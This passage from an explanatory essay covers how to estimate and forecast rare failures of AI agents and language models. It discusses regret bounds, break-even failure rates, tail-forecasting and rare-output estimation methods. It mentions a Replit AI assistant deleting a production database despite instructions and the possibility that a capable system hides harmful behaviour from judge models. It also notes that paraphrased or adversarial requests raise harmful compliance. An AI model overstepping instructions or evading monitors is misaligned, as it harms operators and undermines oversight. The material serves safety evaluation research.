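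His formal version compares the system with an ideal one that acts as people want. Let ρ (rho) be the largest difference in value between two actions at any step, assuming ideal behaviour afterwards. Let k be the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can train it on the results of an earlier one. Over T decisions, the total loss should be at most

$$C \rho k \sqrt{T}$$

for some constant C. As in the performance difference lemma, the total is a sum of losses at individual steps. The average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. With C and k both equal to 1, it is at most 1% of ρ after 10,000 decisions and 0.1% after a million.

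The total loss can still grow forever, so an agent can meet this goal without ever playing perfectly. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. There is a proof for convex loss functions, which have no misleading local minima, but not for neural networks, where Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar.

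He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster. If people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, their situation may deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which matters much alone.

### Break-even failure rates

Let b be the benefit of a successful episode, c the cost of a failure, and p the failure rate. Using the agent is better than not using it if (1 − p)b is greater than pc, which means

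$$p < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

The right-hand side is the *break-even failure rate*. The delivery robot's failure rate of 1 in 2,000 may be far below it or far above it, depending on the cost of a failure:

| Cost of a failure, in successful deliveries | Break-even failure rate | Net benefit of ten million deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 51 | 9.7 million |
| 1,999 | 1 in 2,000 | 0 |
| 1 million | about 1 in a million | −5 billion |
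| 100 million | about 1 in 100 million | −500 billion |

The last row uses the ratio from Uesato and colleagues' example of a car company, for which one accident cancels the benefit of 100 million good miles. If the robot's falls were that serious, its failure rate would have to drop by a factor of 50,000 before the robot was worth using.

Expected return can still be a reasonable target, provided that the reward includes the full cost of an accident. But an evaluator can only estimate the expected return. A test of 100 deliveries would probably show no falls, in which case the estimated benefit would be positive in every row of the table.

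The break-even rate also assumes that the alternative is to do nothing. The RAND calculation used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. If "accident" means a death, human drivers narrowly fail the company's test too. A self-driving car with a rate of 1.05 would also fail, but it would be slightly safer than the drivers it replaced.

The formula changes if a failure ends the project. If regulators ban the robot after its first fall, it will complete 1,999 deliveries on average, however many its owner had planned. To have a 90% chance of completing ten million, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 95 million.

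### Heavy use and hostile users

A language model that fails on one in a million requests and answers a million requests a day will fail once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%. A footnote in Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, uses an approximation that would put this chance at 100%, but it works only when the expected number of failures is small. Like pass^k, the chance of a day without failures falls as the number of requests rises.

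Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several language models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

Small changes in wording also mattered. Another model, Phi-4, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one request, but the most effective of 25 rewordings raised it to 19%. The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases, not optimised to defeat the model. A failure rate measured on one set of requests may therefore greatly understate the rate for people who phrase the same requests differently.

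Someone who wants the agent to fail can make it fail far more often than it does in ordinary use, as the attack on KataGo showed. If other people gain from the agent's failures, the failure rate from ordinary use is the wrong number to use in a break-even calculation.

### Failure targets in aviation and industry

According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If the delivery robot makes ten deliveries an hour, it falls once every 200 hours, which is five million times the aviation limit. But that limit covers only catastrophic failures, and losing a parcel is not catastrophic.

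Rabanser and colleagues say that SIL 4, the strictest safety level in industrial control, requires a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000. Engineering references more often give a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per demand, where a demand is each time the safety system has to act. These rates aren't directly comparable to an aircraft's failure rate per hour, because a system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands but has to act only once a year will fail dangerously about once in 88 million hours.

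Testing alone could not show that an aircraft meets the aviation target. The rule of three would require three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Safety engineers therefore also analyse the ways a system can fail. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of possible failure modes in reactors. An engineer can estimate how often two pumps will both break, but nobody has a comparable list of parts and faults for a neural network.

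### Forecasting from near-failures

OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how often its models will misbehave, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that simulation becomes less informative for very rare events. Another approach is to extrapolate from near-failures in a small test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a language model may answer the same query differently each time. A query's *elicitation probability*, p, is the probability that the answer shows some unwanted behaviour. Even if every answer in a test is harmless, some queries come closer to producing a failure than others. Each query gets a score

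$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which is higher for riskier queries. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies rare extremes, shows that for many distributions the top end is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

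For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The logarithm of p has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4 in powers of ten. Under the straight-line assumption, it shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer:

| Riskiest query among | Approximate elicitation probability | Basis |
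|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

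The forecast works only if the tail stays straight and the test includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. Neither assumption holds for the delivery robot. Ordinary deliveries never end in a fall, and deliveries with a broken lift always do. If the lift works throughout the test, there are no near-failures to extrapolate from.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, designed a reinforcement learning task in which a small test usually misses the dangerous layouts. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, while the common ones contain none. A test of 96 layouts has about an 87% chance of including no traps, but a further 1,920 layouts almost always include some. Forecasts from the smaller set therefore tended to underestimate the agent's worst loss of expected return. The forecasting method also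 underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models they tested on real prompts marked as toxic.

The researchers responded by training the agent itself to make the forecast accurate. In the grid task, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and the worst loss by a factor of 3.5. Ordinary training for higher return reduced them by factors of 15 and 2.6, so training for accurate forecasts had no clear advantage in forecasting until they also applied a statistical correction. Better forecasts also do not guarantee safer behaviour. In one language-model experiment without the usual safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

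### Estimating a failure rate without seeing a failure

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability that a small language model, given a random input, would output a particular token next. These probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running the models on 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

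One method for estimating the probability of a rare output extrapolates from the network's internal activity, so it can give an estimate even if the output never appears in the samples. It splits the activity for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the rare output requires both parts to be unusually high, and each is high for one input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, the output has a probability of one in a million. The combined samples will reflect this probability even if no real input had both parts high.

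The method fails when the parts are not independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, gave better estimates overall, but it needs to find such inputs. For a secure hash function, which scrambles its input, that search is hopeless, yet the probability of each output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

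The best method also depends on how much harm underestimates and overestimates each do. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method estimates a rare event in stages, so a one-in-a-million event might become six successive one-in-ten events. It was usually more accurate when they penalised both kinds of error about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tended to err in the other direction.

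Estimates that use no samples exist only for simpler cases. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work that calculates such probabilities mathematically for wide networks with random weights. Nobody has shown that this works for a large trained model.

Other recent methods still sample, but more efficiently. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and devote more computation to partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

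Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case on new queries, with good results. However, they split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so most of the "new" queries paraphrased requests that were also in the test set. This made the task easier than forecasting the worst case on queries from unfamiliar users.

### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether people can reverse errors. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from Replit, a software company, that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Recovery may take an afternoon if a recent backup exists, but without one the loss may end the business. An operator can test this by deleting a copy of the database and timing the recovery. For harms that nobody can safely stage, such as injuries, the best evidence is the record of past accidents and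 an analysis of the largest loss the agent could cause before someone stops it.

People who rely on averages also tend to assume that failures are independent. If the delivery robot's falls are independent, ten million deliveries will produce about 5,000, with a standard deviation of only 71. But if the owner runs 1,000 identical robots that all fall at once whenever a power cut stops every lift in the city, and five power cuts are expected in ten million deliveries, the average is still 5,000 falls, but there is a 3% chance of 10,000 or more. The owner may also be unable to cope with 1,000 falls in one morning.

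Failure records can show this kind of clustering. If failures are independent, the variance of the daily count should be close to its mean, while in the power-cut example it would be about 1,000 times the mean. A shared cause that has not yet occurred will not appear in the records, so developers should also simulate events that would affect every copy of the agent. An attacker is another shared cause, because a method that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others.

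Christiano's argument also depends on someone noticing the errors, because developers cannot train an agent on mistakes they have recorded as successes. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the language models they use as judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable system might hide harmful behaviour from them. Operators can plant known errors to measure how many their monitoring catches, and audit a random sample of episodes recorded as successful. But if an auditor checks 3,000 apparently successful deliveries and finds no hidden failures, the true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000. At that rate, ten million deliveries would contain about 10,000 unnoticed failures, twice the number of falls in the owner's records.
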